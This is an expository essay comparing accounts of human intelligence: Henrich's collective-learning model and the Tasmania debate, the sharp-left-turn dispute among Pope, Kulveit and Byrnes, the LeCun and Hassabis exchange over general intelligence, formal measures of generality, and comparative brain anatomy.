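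The two teams disagree about how much people understand, but both found that chains of participants improved the wheel. Neither result fits the idea that one clever person has to see the whole solution. But the 2019 experiment had no participants who made 25 attempts alone, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from passing the wheel on and how much from extra practice. A wheel with four sliding weights can also improve a lot through blind adjustment, whereas most random changes to a reactor core would make it worse, and some would make it dangerous.

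### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a population's skills should grow and when they should decay. Suppose *N* people learn to make fishhooks, and each tries to copy the best maker of the previous generation. Most do worse, because they can see the finished hook and the maker's hands but have to guess the rest. A few do better, through luck or a mistake that turns out well.

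Let *a* be the amount by which the most common result falls short of the best maker's skill, and let *b* measure how widely the learners' results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. On this curve, the best of *N* people is on average *b* ln *N* above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The mean is itself 0.577*b* above the most common result. So the learners copy someone who is *b* ln *N* better than the old average, lose *a* in the copying, and get 0.577*b* back thanks to the long tail:

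change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if this is positive, which means that *N* must exceed exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577). The minimum is about 616 learners for a craft with *a*/*b* = 7 and about 1,674 for a harder craft with *a*/*b* = 8. Each increase of 1 in *a*/*b* multiplies the minimum by about 2.7.

Suppose a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000. The easier craft still improves, but by 0.48*b* per generation instead of 1.87*b*. The harder one goes from a gain of 0.87*b* to a loss of 0.52*b*, and the group gradually forgets it. Nobody's brain has changed, but the smaller group has fewer good makers to copy. *Model 9*, a tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, points out that the larger group also had others who could carry on the tradition if some failed to pass on their skill.

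In the equation, if everyone makes the same mistake, *a* is large and *b* is small, so the craft decays. Different mistakes make *b* larger, which gives the next generation more to choose from. In a later defence of the model, Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" covered knowledge too, so the same reasoning could apply to a body of theory.

Intelligence affects *a* and *b*, since a quicker learner loses less in copying. Henrich assumed that these abilities are the same across human groups, so in his model the differences between groups come from population size. That assumption fails between species, and the equation can then be used to compare the effect of better brains with that of more learners. A change in the brain that lowered *a*/*b* from 8 to 7 would help a population as much as having 2.7 times as many learners. On this model, a modest improvement in learning could therefore have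 a large effect on what a species knows.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after that.

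Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children and allowed for work that only one sex did, which gave about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the oldest people. That range falls between the two thresholds above, so a craft with *a*/*b* = 7 would survive on the island and one with *a*/*b* = 8 would decay. But nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a Tasmanian tool, and Henrich hoped that experiments with ancient crafts would supply the values.

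Some archaeologists thought Tasmanians gave up certain tools because the tools were of no use in a cold maritime climate. Henrich compared the Tasmanians with foragers who lived in a similar climate in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Fuegians hunted with bows, nets and four kinds of barbed spear, and made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

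Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the historical account. They pointed out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one took only a few simple steps, breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. If the most difficult skills disappear first, as the model implies, these should have been lost before bone points.

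The critics also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best maker. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that if they learn only from parents, the link with population size disappears. The critics also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex culture. Two found that larger populations had more complex culture. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk.

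*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave a good answer to the objection about learning from parents. The 2004 paper had already considered the case in which people copy the best maker only a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole equation by *p*, which slows progress but leaves the threshold unchanged. The effect disappears only when *p* is zero, and the 2016 paper cites foragers who do learn from great hunters and shamans outside the family. It also cites laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or built up more complex skills.

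Henrich and colleagues' reply to the six negative studies is less satisfying. They argued that census size is the wrong measure because the model depends on how many people share information, and a small band in regular contact with its neighbours belongs to a large pool. This follows from the model, but until someone measures contact separately, a defender can explain away almost any failed prediction by supposing that the groups were more connected than they looked. They left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper and said that the theory depended little on it. The equation explains how a population with unchanged brains could gain or lose technology, but it is much less certain whether population size drove particular changes in prehistory.

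### Has AI already had its cultural leap?

If culture explains the human leap, the analogy with AI changes. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) uses this point to argue against the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the sudden spread of AI abilities to new domains that he expects. Pope agrees that humans made such a leap, but thinks it happened because natural selection is extraordinarily wasteful.

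Almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and the genes it passes on change slowly. By Pope's rough figures, a brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If people pass on just one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still gathers information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Once human ancestors could pass on a useful amount, progress was bound to look explosive, even if their brains were improving smoothly.

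AI developers do not throw learning away like this. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they train it on what earlier generations wrote down. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing the old computation would help only a little. Pope concludes that AI research has no hidden reserve, a billion times larger than what it now uses, that a small discovery could release. He compares people who expect one to carmakers who fear their cars will explode because a rival's did, when the rival had used landmines as hubcaps.

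Pope still thought rapid progress was possible in other ways. AI systems might speed up AI research or collect their own data, for example by running quick cycles of biological experiments. He expected both to cause a smaller jump than culture did and to leave people time to experiment along the way.

His argument fits the period between the first modern humans and the first engineers, when technology changed enormously and brains hardly changed. It is much weaker evidence against a threshold in learning from text. Two systems might read the same library, and one might understand it well enough to combine a result from metallurgy with one from nuclear physics while the other only repeats both. If a small improvement separated them, its effects would appear in many fields at once, because the library already exists.

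Patel suggested to Henrich that AI systems could copy everything they know, exchange it without words, and run in enormous numbers. Henrich saw great potential for a larger collective brain, but worried that such a population would be too uniform and would lose the useful mistakes people make when copying. In the 2004 equation, perfect copies of one model have *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, so the change in skill is zero for a thousand copies or a billion. No skill is lost in copying, but selecting among the copies adds none unless their experiences or attempts differ.

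### Why only humans took off

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit thought Pope's history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Plenty of animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach or serve as models to copy, mothers pass on chemical signals, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have many mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which Kulveit takes as a sign that the brain can copy behaviour in bulk. If passing on learning is so enormously beneficial, and other species had the means to do it, it is strange that they did not gain those benefits.

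Kulveit suggests that the change was the start of a second evolutionary process. Once ideas spread to more than one new person on average, they could multiply and compete as genes do, only faster. This process led to fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives some ancestor a great advantage. A species could be well able to copy the string before anyone had found it, and then change abruptly once someone did.

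A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that none of the ways animals pass on information can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. A beaver can use a dam that another beaver built, but it can't learn from another beaver about a river it has never seen. This objection seems right and supports part of Pope's account, but it makes language the decisive step. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly.

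Henrich gives a different reason why the leap was rare. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and while there is little culture to learn from, an animal does better to use its brain for solving problems on its own. As a result, its species never accumulates enough culture to make learning from others worthwhile. In the interview he suggested that human ancestors escaped this trap two or three million years ago through a lucky combination of circumstances. They already had big brains and free hands, and predators on the savanna may have pushed them into groups of a few hundred, where someone was more likely to know something useful. The climate also began to vary at a rate that suited learning from elders. If the climate changes too slowly, genes can adapt to it, and if it changes too fast, the elders' knowledge is out of date.

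MacLean distinguishes how accumulated culture shaped human thinking from how humans became so cultural in the first place. Pope makes a strong case on the first question, but he also needs an answer to the second, because he claims to know what caused the human leap and that this mechanism does not apply to AI. If the leap depended on an improvement in how brains learn, or on stumbling upon language, then some comparable change in AI systems remains possible. But Kulveit is uncertain about the cause, and someone who doesn't know what caused the human leap can't use it to forecast one in machines either.

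### Judging ideas without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that language models take in ideas about as readily as people do, but says Pope leaves out most of the rest of the process. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that knowledge grows when people produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on those indefinitely. Cassava farmers picked out good recipes by copying healthy households. Byrnes is interested in a faster method he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent.

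He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data and no teacher marked their work. Their judgement also improves as they go. AlphaZero improved without a teacher as well, but it could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. In mathematics, an AI system can get the same kind of feedback from a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Human mathematicians built most of their subject without one, and there is no equivalent for military strategy or for running a business.

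Byrnes considers the cynical objection that fields without an external check, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made hardly any progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this, but replies that experiments only make progress possible, while judgement drives and directs it, since someone has to decide which measurements are worth making and what the results mean. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. If he is right, individual minds deserve some of the credit that Henrich gives to the collective, at least in science. Natural selection works without judgement, but it requires an enormous number of failures, which nuclear engineers try to avoid.

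Byrnes allowed that the AI models of the time had some discernment, but said they could not make its results permanent. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, while a model's correction lasted only as long as the conversation. Kulveit had similarly complained that anything new explained to GPT-4 was gone in the next chat. So these models had read what human culture produced, but could not add to their own knowledge as they worked.

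Developers can get round this by retraining a model on its own best work. Byrnes quotes Pope as saying that a system can improve itself in any domain where it is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Pope and Byrnes therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how much judgement can achieve without new data. Byrnes calls it "complete nonsense" to measure how far an AI system has gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs. He thinks a system with good judgement could discover a great deal in the hundreds of thousands of papers that scientists have already published but analysed poorly.

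## The view that human minds are specialised and generality comes in degrees

Yudkowsky credits human achievements to individual minds and Henrich credits them to communities, but both accept that people have mastered a vast range of problems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the range looks vast only because humans are judging it.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

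In December 2025, as he was leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". His main reason, quoted in Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), was that people feel general because they are good at the problems they can think of, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". He added that many animals do some things better than any human. His favourite example of human limits was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they lack the memory to follow the branching tree of possible moves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

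Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and the large AI models of the day came close to this. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

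The theoretical half of this reply has the same weakness as Ruthenis's appeal to Turing-completeness, because it sets aside limits on time and memory. The remark about inventing chess is stronger because it concerns what finite brains have done, though Henrich could answer that many generations of players shaped the game.

LeCun returned to the argument two months later as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. That comparison works because better chess players exist, but nobody can say whether humans are bad at inventing reactors, because nothing else has ever invented one. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, and a mind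 that can build a tool for a job it does badly can do more than its unaided performance suggests.

Goldfeder and colleagues also respond to the point about Turing machines. They say that even if brains qualify as Turing machines in theory, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

### Counting the problems a brain cannot solve

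LeCun had explained in a 2019 interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, how thin that sliver is. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits at a time, and recognising something means following a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of those bits. With three fibres there would be 2³ = 8 patterns, and a rule could answer yes or no to each one independently, so there would be 2⁸ = 256 rules. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules.

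In the interview, LeCun gave the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The number of rules is 2^(2^1,000,000). Suppose a brain has 10^14 connections between its neurons and each connection stores ten bits. The brain then holds 10^15 bits, so it can be in at most 2^(10^15) states, and it can follow at most one rule in each. That is more than enough states for 2^1,000,000 rules, but far too few for the correct number, whose exponent has 301,030 digits while the brain's has 16.

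LeCun's conclusion therefore holds, and no brain could follow more than a tiny fraction of the possible rules. But the proof uses only the fact that brains are finite, so it applies equally to chimpanzees, pocket calculators and any data centre. It cannot show that humans are more specialised than anything else.

Almost all of these rules also have no structure to learn. The shortest way to state one is to list its answer to every pattern, and that list would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Learning some of the answers gives no clue to the rest, so every learner would have to guess. Engineering problems are much more regular. Moving a reactor's fuel rods slightly further apart usually changes the chain reaction only modestly, and the same physical laws hold throughout the core. A mind that can use such regularities can learn a great deal from a few examples.

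LeCun's other thought experiment is better evidence of specialisation. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other children. Nobody has done the experiment, but artificial networks behave as he expects. A network that connects every input to every unit learns scrambled pictures as easily as normal ones, while a network with local connections loses its advantage. The scrambled input still has plenty of structure, which a different architecture could learn but the visual cortex probably could not.

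A person can still get round the limits of the visual cortex. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a scientist with recordings from the scrambled optic nerve could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points and write a program to restore the picture.

LeCun also used the example of a gas, which physicists describe by its pressure, volume and temperature, lumping the motion of individual molecules together as heat. He suggested that this motion might contain strong patterns that humans are not wired to perceive. It might, but humans can't perceive neutrons either, and reactor designers calculate what neutrons will do. People certainly cannot solve some problems, and there are probably some that nobody will ever think of. Being unable to sense something is a much weaker obstacle, because people can reason about it from its effects.

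### Two ways to measure generality

The counting argument treats all possible problems as equally important. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter avoided this when they defined universal intelligence in 2007. Informally, they meant an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The exact version is a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over all computable environments μ

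Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to specify counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

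Suppose there are four environments with complexities of 3, 4, 5 and 5 bits, weighted 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 4-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.0625. A generalist that earns half the reward in all four scores 0.125. The score is continuous, so on this measure generality comes in degrees, and there is no threshold at which an agent becomes general.

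The formula also gives almost no weight to any one of LeCun's patternless rules, because a program for it would be extremely long. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language affects the scores so much that they called the measure entirely subjective.

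Legg and Hutter shared LeCun's view of human intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the pair preferred the word "universal" because they thought human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the model. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, similarly argues that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a randomly chosen, complicated computer program. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it either.

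In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. He argued that a test of intelligence should not score skill itself, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), its experience, and how far the test goes beyond that experience. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess, while a grandmaster plays perhaps tens of thousands in a lifetime. AlphaZero is the stronger player but the less efficient learner, although a fair comparison would also count what the grandmaster knew about the world before learning chess.

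Chollet insisted on a stated scope because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, so a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. Chollet's example was finding routes between dots on a page. People are good at finding nearly the shortest route, but they are worse at finding the longest one than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. He therefore called human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

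Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a contradiction in terms, though they say their own definition is closest to Chollet's. But people often use "general" in his limited sense, as when they call a doctor who does not do heart surgery a general practitioner.

Chollet's measure is harder to apply to reactor designers, who learn the subject in a few years from textbooks that condense the work of thousands of researchers. The students look like extremely efficient learners if only the few thousand pages they read count as experience, but much less so if the work that went into the books counts too. In that case, some of the credit belongs to the accumulated culture Henrich describes.

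### The modular mind

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did much to found evolutionary psychology, also thought the human mind was specialised, but they based this on biology instead of counting. They argued that natural selection builds a separate mechanism for each problem our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing food, finding a mate or catching cheats.

A strong argument against a single all-purpose learner is that it would need a sign that it is doing well, and the right sign differs from one problem to the next. Close kinship is a reason to share food with someone but also a reason not to have children with them. The harm from inbreeding appears only in the next generation, so nobody could learn to avoid it by trial and error in one lifetime.

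Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but typically fewer than a quarter of people get it. In another version, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is identical. Cosmides and Tooby reported that 65 to 80 per cent solve versions in which breaking the rule means cheating, and they concluded that the mind has a mechanism for detecting cheats.

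Other psychologists doubted this explanation. In 1995, Dan Sperber and two colleagues wrote versions of the puzzle that had nothing to do with cheating, but whose stories made it natural to look for a case that broke the rule. People scored well above the usual level. A general reasoner that needs a hint about what matters could produce the same results.

The argument about kinship also proves less than Cosmides and Tooby wanted. In Yudkowsky's description of search, a mind predicts the result of an action with *f* and rates that result with *u*. The kinship argument shows that selection had to supply different ratings for food, mates and allies, but the same machinery for learning and prediction could still serve all of them.

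Cosmides and Tooby knew their view also had to explain engineering. In a 2002 chapter they distinguished dedicated intelligence, like a spider's skill at building webs, from improvisational intelligence, which deals with one-off situations by using facts that hold only at that place and time. They thought humans had both, and that improvisation depends on many specialised mechanisms and on others that keep track of where and when a piece of information is true. They accepted that people can do unusual things in novel domains, but differed from Yudkowsky about what that ability consists of.

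### Hanson's case for tools and content

Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to machines in late 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought that a mind's competence came mostly from a large stock of tools and knowledge, which he called content and which the mind acquires piece by piece, and much less from a clever overall design. He agreed with Douglas Lenat that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he praised Cyc, a project in which Lenat and his staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

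If content matters most, a small AI team with one brilliant insight could not get far ahead of everyone else, because it would still have to collect the content. Projects that traded knowledge and tools would overtake any that worked alone.

A nuclear plant needs separate specialists in neutron physics, heat flow, metallurgy, control systems and earthquakes, which seems to fit Hanson's view. But any of them could have trained in one of the other fields instead, which again suggests that people have a general way of learning.

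Language models offer some support for each side. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through one training procedure applied to a huge body of text, without anyone entering it fact by fact.

### Whether it matters that no mind is perfectly general

Yudkowsky accepts many of these limits. He says people program so much worse than they run and throw because they have to program with parts of the brain that evolved for seeing and hearing.

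He also has a neater proof than LeCun's that no mind can solve everything. A secure hash function turns any text into a code from which it is practically impossible to recover the text. Someone could choose a long random text, calculate its code, and write a tiny program that only prints the text. That program would correctly answer the question "which text has this code?", but no superintelligence in the physical universe could, unless it got hold of the program or its author.

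No mind is perfectly general, but some can solve more problems than others. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is still remarkable, and that an AI system's generality could still jump sharply when it gains some central set of abilities. On LeCun's count, humans and chimpanzees both solve practically none of the possible problems, so his measure gives them the same score and is no use for comparing a species that built nuclear reactors with one that did not.

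However, the reply shows only that there is a difference to explain. A long series of small improvements could have produced it, and so could Henrich's accumulated culture or Hanson's growing stock of tools. All three are compatible with generality coming in degrees, and they explain the difference as well as a sudden jump does.

Yudkowsky also separates generality from human-level ability. Humans inherited skills such as running, throwing and outwitting one another along with whatever makes them general. A machine without those skills might be weaker than a person overall and still be able to learn a very wide range of subjects. If so, generality and level of performance are separate scales.

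### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Hassabis concedes that finite minds must specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, credit people with "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize", though only within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. Reactor design is hard to fit into that range unless the range is stretched to cover anything people turn out to be able to learn. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men thought the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

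Much of LeCun's objection is to the name. In 2019 he was content with "human-level intelligence", but in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". A label can still be useful without a sharp definition. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a recent argument that some AI systems already have general intelligence, in which humans are the clearest example of it and the pocket calculator, despite its superhuman arithmetic, is a clear example of its absence.

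LeCun's own standard for intelligence is also close to what others mean by generality. According to The Decoder, he thinks intelligence lies more in solving new problems without prior training than in accumulated knowledge or skill. He applied a similar standard on 22 November 2026, when the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk took the proof as a sign of superintelligence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of data still lacked a car that could drive itself everywhere. One reader objected that the teenager had had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers.

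The first reader's objection is about how to count experience, which Chollet's measure was designed to do. In his complaint, LeCun assumes that humans can pick up unfamiliar skills quickly and that machines should do the same. Someone who uses humans as the standard for quick learning in new situations has accepted most of what Hassabis means by calling humans general.

### What the next skill costs

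There is still disagreement about how much a mind that already has many skills gives up by adding another. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will outperform generalists. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each one, and each share approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that set a new standard of accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, the only task it was designed for. They doubt that an AI that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will match a specialist at either.

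The energy argument depends on the tasks having nothing in common. If they share most of their work, as driving red cars and driving blue cars do, practice at one also builds skill at the other. So the case for specialists depends on how much different domains have in common, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics were already arguing about.

The 2014 forum post gives an example in which specialised minds are more powerful than balanced ones. It imagines three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplies the scores to measure a mind's power. Suppose that minds with the scores (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder should choose the most specialised one. Combining specialists may not help. If joining a (100, 5, 5) mind to a (5, 100, 5) mind gives only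 (21, 21, 5), the combined mind has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone.

These numbers are invented. The post originally suggested that a general mind which later specialises may be a poor way to get good at something. A commenter objected that people became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution could have produced specialists in either field. The post's author then added the numbers, and also replied that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last. The commenter pointed out that this implies a threshold. A species whose intelligence rises slowly would set off a technological explosion soon after reaching that minimum, while its general intelligence was still poor on any absolute scale.

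Recent AI is some evidence against Goldfeder and colleagues' view. Claude, which worked with Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis, is not a specialist in number theory and also writes software and answers everyday questions. A specialist using the same computing power might have found the proof sooner, but nobody has built one to compare.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts, and they cite models that send each query to a different subset of their parameters. This exception lets almost any success by a general-purpose system count as a success for specialisation. To test the claim, someone would have to measure whether adding the hundredth skill takes such a system as many resources as adding the tenth did.

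## Whether the brain needed new parts

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system with many skills to need specialised parts to match specialists. The human brain is a good test of this, because anatomists can count its cells and compare its regions with an ape's. Whether natural selection mostly enlarged an old design or added something new also bears on how far a machine could get through scale alone.

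### A larger primate brain

For decades, textbooks stated that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In 2007 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked senior colleagues where the numbers came from, and none could name an original source. Her laboratory had a new method of breaking brain tissue down into an even mixture and counting the cells in samples of it.

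*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the number of neurons in the human brain with a rule drawn from other primates. In primates, brain mass grows roughly as *N*^1.056, where *N* is the number of neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times as heavy. In rodents the exponent is 1.55, because the neurons also get bigger, and the same increase makes the brain 35 times as heavy. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms, the primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons and the rodent rule predicts 12 billion. The average man's brain has 86 billion.

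| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,200 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant's total comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), which reports that 97.5 per cent of its neurons are in the cerebellum. The review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the figure for the elephant's cortex. If the number of neurons explains human ability, it must be the number in the cortex that matters. The long-finned pilot whale is a possible exception even to that. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human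 number, though they used a different counting method. Pilot whales have no hands and cannot light fires, so they could be intelligent without being able to build anything.

The human cortex also has fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, 16 billion instead of 25 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, but the shortfall is about a third. This counts against the idea that selection gave humans unusually many cortical neurons for their brain size.

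*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the number of neurons at about 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, roughly a third as many as in humans. Herculano-Houzel suggested that ability could rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there might be a threshold. If so, more of the same tissue could have had enormous consequences. But by the same estimates gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and gorillas did not make a leap in ability like the human one. Either the threshold lies between gorillas and humans, or neuron numbers are only part of the explanation.

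A count of neurons also leaves out how they connect. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron connects to 10,000 others, whatever the size of the brain. Each would then connect to one in 2.8 million neurons in a chimpanzee and one in 8.6 million in a human. Growth alone can therefore change the brain's architecture, because when each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, some regions have to become more separate or long-distance links more selective.

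Evolution could also have added something small outside the cortex. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into reward signals that teach each part what to learn and when. He thinks the cortex might be a very general prediction engine, though he stresses that nobody knows. A change that made infants find speech more rewarding, for example, could involve a group of cells deep in the brain too small to notice among its 86 billion neurons, and still alter what the cortex went on to learn.

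### Is the front of the brain too big?

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is important for planning and for keeping several things in mind, as a reactor designer must when a change to the coolant affects the fuel. It is an obvious candidate for a part of the brain that selection specially enlarged. Over a century ago, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it makes up 29 per cent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus monkeys, according to the review *The prefrontal cortex*.

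Modern measurements have not settled the matter. In *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (2018), Donahue, Glasser and colleagues mapped the prefrontal cortex in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. They found that its share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and its share of the white matter, which contains the long fibres between regions, was up to 1.7 times as large. However, *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal cortex has about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

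These results can all be true, because a region can take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons if its cells are further apart and have more connections between them. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts the human prefrontal cortex at 10 per cent of the grey matter by weight but only 7.6 per cent of the neurons. It drew the boundary at the front edge of the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. This landmark is easy to find but leaves out prefrontal tissue further back, so the method will miss the difference if humans have more of that tissue than other primates do.

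Even by Brodmann's numbers, growth of the whole cortex explains more of the increase in prefrontal area than any special enlargement does. The human cortex has about four times the area of the chimpanzee's, so humans would have four times as much prefrontal cortex even if its share had stayed the same. With the share at 29 per cent in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees, they have nearly seven times as much. The rest of the increase may not be specific to the prefrontal region. According to the review *A Brain for Speech*, recent evidence suggests that this region grew together with other higher-order areas at the side and back of the brain, while areas for movement and the senses changed less. Selection seems to have enlarged the existing design unevenly, perhaps expanding its connections most.

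### New genes and old tissue

Some of the DNA responsible for the growth is new. ARHGAP11B, an altered partial copy of an older gene, arose about five million years ago, after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden put it into mouse embryos. The stem cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and in about half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. In 2020 the same group found that marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger and more folded cortex.

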